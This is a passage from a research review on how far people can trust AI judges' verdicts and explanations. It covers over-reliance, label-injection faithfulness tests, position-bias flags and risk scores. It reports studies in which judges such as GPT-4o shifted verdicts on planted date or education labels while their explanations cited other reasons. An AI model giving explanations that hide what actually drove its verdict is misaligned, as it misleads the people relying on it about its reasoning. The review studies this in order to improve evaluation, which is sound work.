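2. Reading a 200-word explanation takes about 50 seconds, a third of the available time, and leaves less for the application.
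3. The screener can still judge whether the explanation is clear, specific and consistent.
4. If it is, they infer that the verdict is probably sound and reject the application.

Step 4 is reasonable when a colleague writes the explanation, because it is hard to give specific, coherent reasons without having done the work. A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong verdict almost as easily as for a right one, so fluency is a much weaker sign that its verdict is right.

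Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

odds that the verdict is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of convincing reasons if right / chance of convincing reasons if wrong)

Suppose an AI judge is right 70% of the time and gives convincing reasons for 95% of its right verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. Convincing reasons should then raise a reader's confidence in a verdict only from 70% to 71%. A reader who assumes that only 30% of wrong verdicts come with convincing reasons will be 88% confident. That reader's logic is sound, but they underestimate how often the judge can argue convincingly for a wrong verdict.

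The Solve experiment provides some direct support for this account. In the 2025 version of their paper, Lane and colleagues report that screeners aligned with GPT-4 because its explanations were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. That consistency is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right, because five explanations from one model may all repeat the same misreading. Five people separately finding fault with an application would be much stronger evidence against it.

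The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for most of the screeners. When GPT-4 rejected an application on subjective grounds without giving reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject it too. Lane and colleagues think these screeners were looking for the problem themselves, and that screeners who were given an explanation saw no need to look. The click data can't establish this, because the researchers did not control how much anyone clicked. Someone who already disliked an application may have clicked more to find a reason for rejecting it.

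When participants judging exam answers found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning, but a helpful one was much weaker evidence that the answer was right.

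### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance by making mistakes easier to find. Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. In an earlier experiment, people could check an AI's answer to a reading-comprehension question either by doing the exercise themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the answer without doing either.

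A simple way to express this is that checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong verdict

Suppose a wrong verdict creates ten minutes of extra work for a developer, who thinks the verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong. Checking it is worthwhile if the check takes less than three minutes, so the developer will skip a five-minute check. An explanation that points to the exact sentence at fault might shorten the check to one minute, and the developer would then do it. If the explanation only sounds good, the check still takes five minutes, but the developer's estimate of the chance of error falls to 12%, as in the example above, and the developer would skip even a two-minute check.

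The same explanation can do both, so its overall effect depends on which effect is larger. This would explain much of the variation between the experiments. It fits the study by Cohen and colleagues, in which written explanations seemed to help with written law-school questions but not with visual puzzles. In the Solve experiment, explanations did not make rejections on objective grounds more influential. Screeners could look up those grounds in the application, and screeners who clicked more were also more likely to override those rejections if they had an explanation.

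Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study could check almost nothing, because they couldn't tell by reading whether a student who studied five to ten hours a week had passed the course. Explanations increased their reliance without improving their accuracy, as this account predicts. The reasoning traces in the exam experiment fit the account less well, since they seemed to help people who couldn't solve the problems. Those people may have recognised a muddled argument even when they couldn't have written a correct one.

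### Which of these findings apply to an AI judge?

Only the Solve experiment tested an AI that judged other people's work. In the other experiments, the AI predicted facts about people, solved exam problems or assessed factual claims. The finding that plain reasons can increase reliance probably applies to AI judges too, because their users also read a verdict with reasons and decide whether to accept it. The Solve results are consistent with this.

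The exact rates of over-reliance are less likely to transfer to AI judges. Someone using an AI judge can normally check its reasons against the essay or summary, whereas participants in the exam experiment could not check the reasons for a physics answer without knowing the physics. A teacher reading feedback on one short essay can make this check, but a developer with 5,000 verdicts to get through has no time to, and may rely on the explanations much as a hurried screener does.

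When a task has no right answer, an AI's reasons can change the user's standard as well as their verdict. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. At several points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments.

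The participants in that experiment weren't necessarily wrong, so their behaviour doesn't count as over-reliance. The experiment also can't show how much the arguments contributed, because the researchers varied which option the agent favoured, not whether it gave reasons. But users of an AI judge could be influenced in the same way when they ask it for the "best" summary without defining "best". They might adopt the judge's idea of a good summary and then find that its verdicts match their own.

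None of these experiments tested a ranking judge. A ranking judge's reasons compare two items, such as "B is clearer than A", and a reader with both texts open may find that easier to check than a claim that B is clear enough to pass. But the reasons can also make a trivial difference sound decisive. An experiment could separate these effects by showing people wrong verdicts from both kinds of judge, with and without reasons, and counting how many they accept.

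## What makes an explanation good enough to check a verdict by?

A user can check a verdict by its explanation if the explanation points to something they can find in the work, such as a wrong date or a missing price. The explanation doesn't need to describe how the AI judge reached its verdict, which helps because judges often leave out things that affected their decisions.

### Plausible, faithful and checkable

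Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" and picks answer 2 only because it is labeled as written by an expert. The judge could give any of these explanations.

| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Checkable against the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer 2 is clearer and more complete." | Yes | No | Barely |
| "Only answer 2 explains why the sky isn't violet." | Yes | No | Yes |
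| "An expert wrote answer 2." | To some readers | Yes | No |

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, faithful if it names what actually caused the verdict, and checkable if readers can compare it with the work being judged. Readers can check whether answer 2 is better by looking for the point about violet in both answers, but to tell whether the judge is fair, they also need the explanation to mention the expert.

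Users often treat a plausible explanation as a faithful one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions. Nine took its explanations as at least partly describing how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. One participant with technical knowledge instead thought ChatGPT had learned in training to write text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

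### Reasons that fit the wrong verdict

Readers can rarely spot a wrong verdict by checking whether the explanation supports it, because it usually does. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators had already chosen the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. The researchers then showed readers 390 of the judges' explanations, without the questions or answers, and asked which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human annotator, readers chose the judge's verdict for 87% of the explanations and the annotator's for only 2%.

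Only one annotator labelled each pair, although someone else reviewed the label, so some of these "wrong" verdicts may have been defensible. The result still shows that judges can give clear explanations for verdicts that people reject. Asking for explanations didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. It lowered the judges' average agreement score by 1.5 points out of 100 when they assessed one criterion at a time. It raised the score by 1.4 points when they assessed all five criteria together, largely because the weakest judges produced more usable verdicts.

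Reasons can even fit a verdict better when they played no part in it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions, writing their reasons either before or after the verdict. A stronger model then checked whether the reasons supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, they did so more often when written after it. Reasons written after a verdict can't have caused it, though they may still describe its cause correctly. In EvalAssist, the assessment comes before the verdict, so it can influence the verdict, but it may still omit other influences.

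### Testing explanations with false labels

Researchers can tell whether an explanation omits a cause only if they know what the cause was. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) therefore added a cause themselves.

1. They gave a judge two answers to the same question and asked it to pick the better one and briefly explain why.
2. They added a made-up label to each answer. For example, one label said that the first answer dated from 2025, and the other said that the second dated from 1950.
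3. They swapped the labels, left the answers and their order unchanged, and asked again.
4. They measured how far the verdicts shifted and searched the explanations for any mention of the labels.

They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. They set the models to give their most likely output so that random variation would not change the verdicts.

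The experiment has two measures:

- verdict shift rate = how often the judge picks the first answer with the labels one way round, minus how often it does so with them swapped
- cue acknowledgment rate = explanations that mention the label / all explanations

GPT-4o picked the first Reddit answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when the label dated it to 2025, but in only 42 when the label dated it to 1950, a verdict shift rate of 30 percentage points. Its explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the dates, so its acknowledgment rate was zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points on the same pairs, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either.

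Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the subtraction used to calculate it gives only a minimum for that share. If 35 of 100 verdicts moved towards the newer label and five moved away from it, 40 would have flipped, but the calculated rate would be 30 points.

The shift rate also sets a minimum for how often a faithful judge should mention the label. If a verdict flips, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts on that pair. GPT-4o flipped on at least 30 pairs, so the date labels decided at least 30 of its 200 verdicts. Faithful explanations would therefore have mentioned the dates at least 15% of the time, which is half the shift rate.

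Preferring the newer answer can be reasonable, since medical advice from 1950 may be out of date. GPT-4o's 18-point shift towards Reddit answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as from an unknown source can be reasonable too. But when a judge has a good reason to consider the date or author, its explanation should still mention it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the explanations were unfaithful than that the verdicts were unfair.

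### When judges did mention the labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Despite the title, some judges did mention the labels. The table shows the results for dates from five of the judges.

| Judge | Shift on Reddit answers (points) | Mentions | Shift on stories (points) | Mentions |
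|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates.

On the Reddit answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates often enough that they could have done so every time the dates decided a verdict. The rates can't show whether this happened, because they combine all the explanations. A better measure would be the share of flipped verdicts whose explanations mention the dates. On the stories, both judges almost never mentioned the dates, although their verdicts still shifted by about 30 points. Users who see a judge mention such an influence on one task can't assume that it will do so as often on another.

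The results for education were similar. When labels described each Reddit answer's writer as educated or uneducated, Gemma mentioned education in 58% of its explanations and Qwen in 76%, while the other judges mentioned it in 7% or fewer. On the stories, Qwen's verdicts shifted by 74 points, so a faithful judge would have mentioned education at least 37% of the time, but Qwen mentioned it 13% of the time.

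Judges can also mention a label that made almost no difference. Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its explanations of Reddit verdicts and Qwen in 46%, but the label shifted their verdicts by only 0 and 3 points. The measure counts any reference to the label, so these explanations may have said that ethnicity was irrelevant. Any that gave it as a reason were unfaithful too. Gender labels had little effect on any judge's verdicts, and no judge mentioned them.

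Each shift comes from only 100 pairs, so the smaller ones are uncertain. GPT-4o's six-point preference for Reddit answers labelled as human rather than machine-written is a net change of six verdicts. Most of the shifts for dates and education are too large to dismiss for that reason, but GPT-4o's figures for dates are the same in both papers, so the later paper isn't independent confirmation. The judges are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. They all compared answers in pairs, so neither experiment shows whether a scoring judge's explanations are more faithful than a ranking judge's.

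### Making the judge quote before it decides

Judges may be less affected by labels if they have to collect evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models judge pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. False labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers then revealed the true labels and recorded how often the judges changed their verdicts.

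Judges that gave a verdict straight away changed it 76–85% of the time. In another version, the judges first had to write notes on each criterion, with exact quotations or references to the text, then score the summaries from those notes alone. They changed their verdicts only 5–22% of the time.

They also declared far more ties, calling 82–94% of the pairs equal when there were no labels, while the judges that answered straight away almost never did. A tie was correct for these summaries, but a judge that readily declares ties might also miss real differences. Tapwal and colleagues call resistance to labels necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge can ignore who wrote a summary and still fail to mention that it preferred the summary for being longer.

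### Checking a verdict one fragment at a time

Quotations also make a verdict easier to check, because the reader can find them in the work. *Evalet* applies this idea to collections of text. For each criterion, its judge picks out the relevant fragments of a text, describes what each one does, rates it positive or negative, and gives a reason. The text's score is the share of its fragments the judge rated positive.

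One example is an explanation of T cells for a young child, in which the cells shoot "special microscopic guns". This fragment helps with the engagement criterion because it personifies the cells, but its war imagery may be a problem for age-appropriateness. A user who saw only a score of 3 out of 5 would not know which phrase to look at. Evalet also groups fragments that do similar things, so a user can see whether the judge treats war imagery the same way in every text.

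Ten practitioners tried both Evalet and a version that gave each text an overall score and justification, and highlighted the relevant fragments without explaining them individually. They reviewed 100 horror stories with one version and 100 advertisements with the other, and had 15 minutes each time to list problems with the texts and with the judge's assessments.

With Evalet, they each found an average of 3.4 cases in which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with them, 48% more than the 2.3 they found with the other version (p = 0.04). They found fewer problems in the texts themselves (2.7 compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

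The extra cases don't necessarily mean that participants became better at catching errors, because a text with eight rated fragments gives a user eight judgments to disagree with, while an overall score gives only one. The researchers also had no independent standard for deciding whether the participant or the judge was right.

The findings about trust come from interviews, not ratings. One participant said that Evalet didn't increase their trust but made it "easier to verify". Others said they could tell which kinds of fragment the judge assessed reliably. When given overall justifications, some participants accepted a score of 100% if the one-line summary seemed sensible, while others ignored the justifications. Seven of the ten participants used the scores to decide which texts to read, whether or not they trusted the scores. These comments suggest that Evalet helped people decide when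 to trust the judge, but they can't show whether those decisions were right.

Judging by fragments has several weaknesses:

- **It can miss the whole.** Participants said they lost sight of structure, coherence and context. In a separate test, the judge flagged sentences about how to stab a balloon as harmful, although they were harmless in context.
- **It gives every fragment equal weight.** A story with nine effective sentences and one that ruins the plot would score 90%.
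- **It can hide what the judge overlooked.** In a test on passages with errors that people had marked, the method found about 90% of the marked sentences. A user who reads only the highlighted fragments will not see the rest.

Even so, Evalet's scores agreed with people's choices between two answers 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a judge that gave overall ratings. The scores are also faithful in a limited sense, because users can see exactly how the fragment ratings produce them, but not what made the model rate a fragment as it did.

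### Sources and contradictions

In a second study, Kim and colleagues tested what helps people catch an AI's mistakes. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
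|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any support, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good checking aid should.

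The best version depends on the AI's accuracy. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with the AI by 6.5 percentage points when it was right and 8.7 when it was wrong, so the explanation makes people more accurate only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If people relied on an AI that is right 90% of the time as they did in the experiment, they would be correct on about 74% of questions with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. The version that leads to the best decisions overall may therefore not be the one that helps people catch the most mistakes.

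Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened at least one were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may have been more likely to open one, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted.

An AI judge can cite the work it is evaluating as its source, and a program can check that a quoted sentence appears there. The user still has to decide whether the sentence deserves the criticism.

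Contradictions are another warning sign. Three of the AI's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Without an explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, so a contradiction roughly cancelled out the explanation's persuasive effect.

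This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources because the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer if its explanation contained one. Even when they were shown an explanation with a contradiction, people usually followed the wrong answer.

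Some contradictions appear only when a user compares several judgments. In an example from Evalet, the judge praises the advertising line "Illuminate your next chapter" for its metaphor but marks down the metaphor in "Calm is just a drop away!" as unoriginal. Either judgment might seem reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the criterion doesn't make clear how to judge wordplay.

### A true reason may not be the real one

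Suppose an AI judge recommends rejecting a job applicant, citing an unexplained two-year gap in their CV. The recruiter confirms the gap is there. The gap may be a good reason to ask the applicant a question, even if the name of their university actually led to the recommendation.

The recruiter still can't conclude that the judge treats applicants fairly. Another applicant with the same gap might have passed, with their experience given as the reason, and both explanations would match the CVs. Similarly, when GPT-4o reversed its verdicts in the label experiment, it could have given a true reason each time if one answer was more complete and the other was clearer.

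Checking an explanation against the work can therefore confirm a flaw, but it can't show why the judge mentioned that flaw or what the judge left out. To test whether the university mattered, the recruiter would have to change its name and run the judge again, preferably on many CVs. Removing the name beforehand would be simpler. That works for names and dates, but not for length, tone or the order of two answers, which can't be hidden from the judge.

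## What do bias indicators tell users, and do they change trust?

EvalAssist checks whether a judge's verdict changes when the order of two answers is reversed, and marks changed verdicts in red. Participants in the experiment at IBM found the mark more helpful when it appeared, but the researchers didn't measure whether it changed participants' trust. A verdict without a mark can still be biased in other ways.

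### How the order-swap test works

With a ranking judge, the test has three steps.

1. The judge sees answer A first and answer B second, and picks a winner.
2. It sees the same two answers with B first and A second, and picks again.
3. The tool compares the two winners. If they differ, it flags the verdict.

A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would choose A in step 1 and B in step 2.

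A scoring judge receives only one answer, so the tool reverses the order of the labels instead. It lists "Yes" before "No" the first time and "No" before "Yes" the second. If the judge's verdict changes from "Yes" to "No", the tool flags it.

Researchers call it a flip when a judge's verdict changes after the order of the two answers is swapped. If one answer is better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the judge is right half the time on flipped pairs, averaged over both orders. The flag doesn't show which verdict to believe.

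### A biased verdict that gets no flag

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about paying for a business-class upgrade. The short one follows the company's policy document. The long one is less faithful because it adds two sentences that aren't in the document. Three judges could compare them as follows.

| What the judge goes by | Winner, short answer first | Winner, long answer first | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
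| Position (picks the first answer) | Short | Long | Yes |
| Length (picks the longer answer) | Long | Long | No |
| Faithfulness | Short | Short | No |

The second judge picks the longer answer in either position, so it is wrong both times but gets no flag. A user who sees only the flags can't distinguish the second judge from the third. The same is true of a judge that prefers a confident tone or its own writing.

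AI judges can strongly prefer longer summaries, though this isn't always a bias, since a longer summary can include more of the article. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won only 57%.

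Other evidence suggests that an answer's length now affects AI judges much less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). They warn that the result may not hold for other tasks because they used only one set of instructions.

Padding an answer with harmless filler, or comparing some of the judge's scores with human ones, can reveal a preference for length that reversing the labels would not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether an instruction to write plainly improves an AI's feedback. The judge rewards length and plain writing is shorter, so the scores show no measurable effect. After the student corrects them with a sample of human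 ratings, the scores show that the instruction helps.

### What users made of the indicator

The idea for EvalAssist's indicator came partly from Pan and colleagues' interviews with eight people who tried an earlier tool, EvaluLLM. Participants knew that judges can be biased and wanted to know what the tool did about it so they could decide how far to trust the results. One noticed that the same model's output always seemed to come first and asked, "Does the system randomly switch positions?" Participants also worried that the judge might be one of the models it was assessing. The indicator addresses only the concern about position, but EvalAssist's users can avoid the other problem by choosing a different judge.

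In the later experiment, position bias appeared in 35% of the evaluations that the 15 participants ran. The rate for individual verdicts was probably lower, because one evaluation covers several outputs. For example, ranking four outputs takes six comparisons. If the researchers counted a ranking as biased when any of its comparisons flipped, and flips were independent, a 7% flip rate per comparison would lead them to count about 35% of rankings as biased.

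After each task, participants rated their agreement with the sentence "The positional bias was helpful in completing this task." Neither the format nor the kind of task significantly affected these ratings. Participants gave higher ratings when position bias had appeared in their results than when it hadn't (t(28) = 2.98, reported p = 0.003).

The statistics behind this comparison are unclear. Fifteen people rating six tasks each should produce 90 ratings, but 28 degrees of freedom imply only 30 values. Ashktorab and colleagues may have averaged each person's ratings, but they don't say so. They also used a test for two independent groups, although the same people rated several tasks and many probably contributed to both groups. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so this test could overstate or understate the evidence. The reported p of 0.003 is also one-sided, and the two-sided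 value for a t of 2.98 with 28 degrees of freedom is about 0.006.

Even if the difference is real, it isn't very informative. The main reason participants gave for low ratings was that no position bias had appeared, so the indicator had nothing to flag. The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than trust, and someone could find a flag very helpful because it led them to distrust a verdict.

The only direct evidence about trust comes from written comments. Ashktorab and colleagues report that participants said bias and the quality of the explanations affected their trust. The researchers don't report how many participants said this, or whether the indicator raised or lowered their trust. None of the three comments they quote about the indicator mentions trust.

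Two of those comments describe a benefit, and both come from the same participant. For the summaries, the participant said the flag "inspired me to simplify the criteria and rephrase them". For the policy answers, the participant took it as a sign that the criterion might need rewording before being used on the whole dataset. Rewording can help if a vague criterion made the decision so close that position affected it. But a user can also keep rewording until the flag disappears without making the judge more accurate.

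The third comment came from a participant who glanced at the indicator, saw no position bias and "did not follow up on that". Not following up is reasonable for position bias, but the missing flag is not a sign that the verdict was fair.

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues say that features such as the position check help to "engender trust" in the evaluation. But a warning should lower trust in the verdicts it marks. An indicator that raised trust in every verdict, including the flagged ones, would make users' trust less well calibrated.

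### How often current judges flip

Stronger AI judges change their verdicts less often when the order of the answers changes, but they still do it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard to judge. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the order changed. Four versions of the MiniMax M2 model did so on 11.7–14.7%, and the newest version had the highest rate of the four. The researchers also padded answers with harmless text. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were less biased by length but still not unbiased.

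How often judges flip depends heavily on the task. Norman and colleagues measured flips for 16 of their judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions where one answer is objectively correct.

| Test | Judges | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | 16 models | 9% (median) |
| JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | The same 16 | 17% (median) |
| LLMBar (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0% |
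| LLMBar (Yang and colleagues) | Four MiniMax models | 11.7–14.7% |
| Summaries of similar length (Zarei and colleagues) | Four models | 24–53% |

GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench's harder questions. The newest models in that study came out in March 2026, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

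The summaries produced the most flips, probably because they were so alike that the judges had little besides their order to go by. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, at 53%, slightly more than a judge choosing at random would have. When it flipped, it tended to favour the summary next to the article. It nearly always favoured the first summary when the article came before the pair, and usually the second when the article came after. Users can't easily spot the pairs likely to flip, because the pairs that flipped were hardly more similar than the pairs that didn't.

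Zarei and colleagues also reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65% when they let the judges call two summaries equal and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. The researchers didn't check the verdicts against human ones. EvalAssist's ranking judge has to choose one of the two outputs, so some of its flags may mark pairs that it would have called equal if it could.

Running the judge again with the answers in the same order can't replace swapping them, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparison, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent (0.992, where 1 is perfect). It was also the most position-biased of the 21 judges, with one position's share of wins 19 points away from the expected 50%.

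### Finding the verdicts that need a second look

Flags can be useful even though they miss most kinds of bias, because a reviewer can use them to decide where to start. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, flips on 120 of them in a swap test, and is right on 90% of the other 880. Without the test, it would make about 60 mistakes on the pairs that flip and 88 on the rest, so it would be right 85% of the time. If a person correctly decides the 120 flagged pairs, that removes the 60 mistakes and raises accuracy to 91%, leaving the 88 mistakes on unflagged pairs. Checking 120 random pairs instead would remove only about 18 mistakes.

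The swap test requires running the judge twice for every verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict flips from the judge's internal activations during the first run, but this works only if the tool can access those activations.

EvalAssist also shows a certainty score, based on the probabilities it uses to pick a verdict. A "Yes" at 52% is much less certain than one at 99%. However, the judge produces these probabilities after writing its assessment. If it has just written that a summary is inadequate, it will probably give "No" a high probability, whether or not the assessment is correct.

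Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combine several signals into a risk score called SCUR. It applies to a panel of judges that decides by majority vote, and it uses up to three measurements:

- **uncertainty (u):** how far the panel as a whole is from clearly favouring one answer
- **mismatch (c):** how far each judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and how unsure the judges are
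- **sensitivity (s):** how much the verdicts change when the order of the answers or the instructions change

Each measurement becomes a percentile from 0 to 1, based on a reference set of other cases, and the score is

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))

In one case, four out of five judges agreed on the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which give a risk of about 0.955, so the method would send the case to a person. In another case, every judge chose the wrong answer. Counting votes would have made that verdict look completely safe, but the judges' verdicts were so sensitive to changes in the set-up that the risk was 0.967.

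The researchers tested the score on five collections of verdicts. The table shows how often the panel was wrong overall, in the half of verdicts where the judges were most confident according to their own probabilities, and in the half with the lowest SCUR scores.

| Test | All verdicts | Most confident half | Lowest-risk half (SCUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 24.1% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
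| MMLU | 23.0% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

On LLMBar, whose answers are meant to fool judges, the judges' confidence didn't help identify safe verdicts. SCUR did better on all five tests, although the last two had few cases. Even so, nearly one in five of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores on Chatbot Arena disagreed with the human preference. SCUR also needs several judges and a set of reference cases, which a developer may have but a teacher with one essay doesn't.

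Some grading tools already use a simpler version of this idea. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a system that uses AI to grade handwritten science and maths work and labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence. Instructors can accept all the grades for homework, but for an exam accept only the high-confidence ones and review the rest themselves. How well this works depends on how often the high-confidence grades are right.

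### Do warnings lower trust only where they should?

Experiments with other kinds of AI show that warnings can reduce trust, but they provide little evidence that trust falls mainly where the AI is wrong.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people sample conversations with a health chatbot. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others first read cards about the risks of language models, some of which were specific to health or explained why the risks arise. The cards reduced general trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. The researchers had predicted that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on the AI, but the cards didn't.

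Trust fell more among people who knew less about AI, and these people had also trusted the chatbot more to begin with. The cards also changed how people compared chatbots with web searches for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. This suggests that participants considered the task to some extent. The experiment didn't test whether they could tell good answers from bad ones, so it doesn't show that their trust became better calibrated.

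*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a warning much closer to a position-bias flag. Its 418 participants assessed an AI's predictions about whether skin marks were cancerous. One of five groups learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same. These changes, like the order of two answers, shouldn't affect the AI's judgment.

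Only this warning reliably affected calibration, meaning how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. That effect isn't necessarily an improvement, since a warning can also push trust too low. The researchers compared trust with measures such as the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases each person saw, so someone could have about the right amount of trust on average without trusting correct predictions more than wrong ones. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the warnings did, and calibration didn't steadily improve as people saw more cases.

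Finding out whether the AI was right seems to help more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how reliable the AI was. But when the AI was consistently unhelpful, reliance fell to roughly chance level only among people who were already very confident in their own answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a qualitative study of 192 participants by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), trust after an AI's errors depended on the situation, including how much was at stake, and participants generally did not come to distrust the AI altogether.

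EvalAssist flags individual verdicts, but none of these experiments did. Such flags could calibrate trust better than a general warning because they show users which verdicts to doubt. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a well-calibrated user would be 85% confident in a verdict before seeing any flags, 50% if it was flagged, and 90% if it wasn't. A missing flag justifies only five percentage points of extra confidence. Users who assumed that unflagged verdicts were correct would become more likely to accept the 88 mistakes that the test can't find.

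## Does what people say about trust match what they do?

What people say about trust often doesn't match what they do. In an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, those who reviewed an AI's mark thought less of the grader than those who reviewed the same mark from a colleague, but they corrected the mark less when it was too harsh. In another experiment, people who called an AI's recommendations poor still followed them. The EvalAssist experiment measured trust only by asking people about it, so it could have missed differences in how they relied on scoring and ranking.

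### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher one student's answer in the teacher's own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The 5 was always wrong. In the harsh scenario, four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient scenario, one part was correct and the fair mark was 2.

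Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had. The researchers assigned the label and the scenario at random. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers calculated

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who corrects it fully has a gap of 0.

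| Scenario | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

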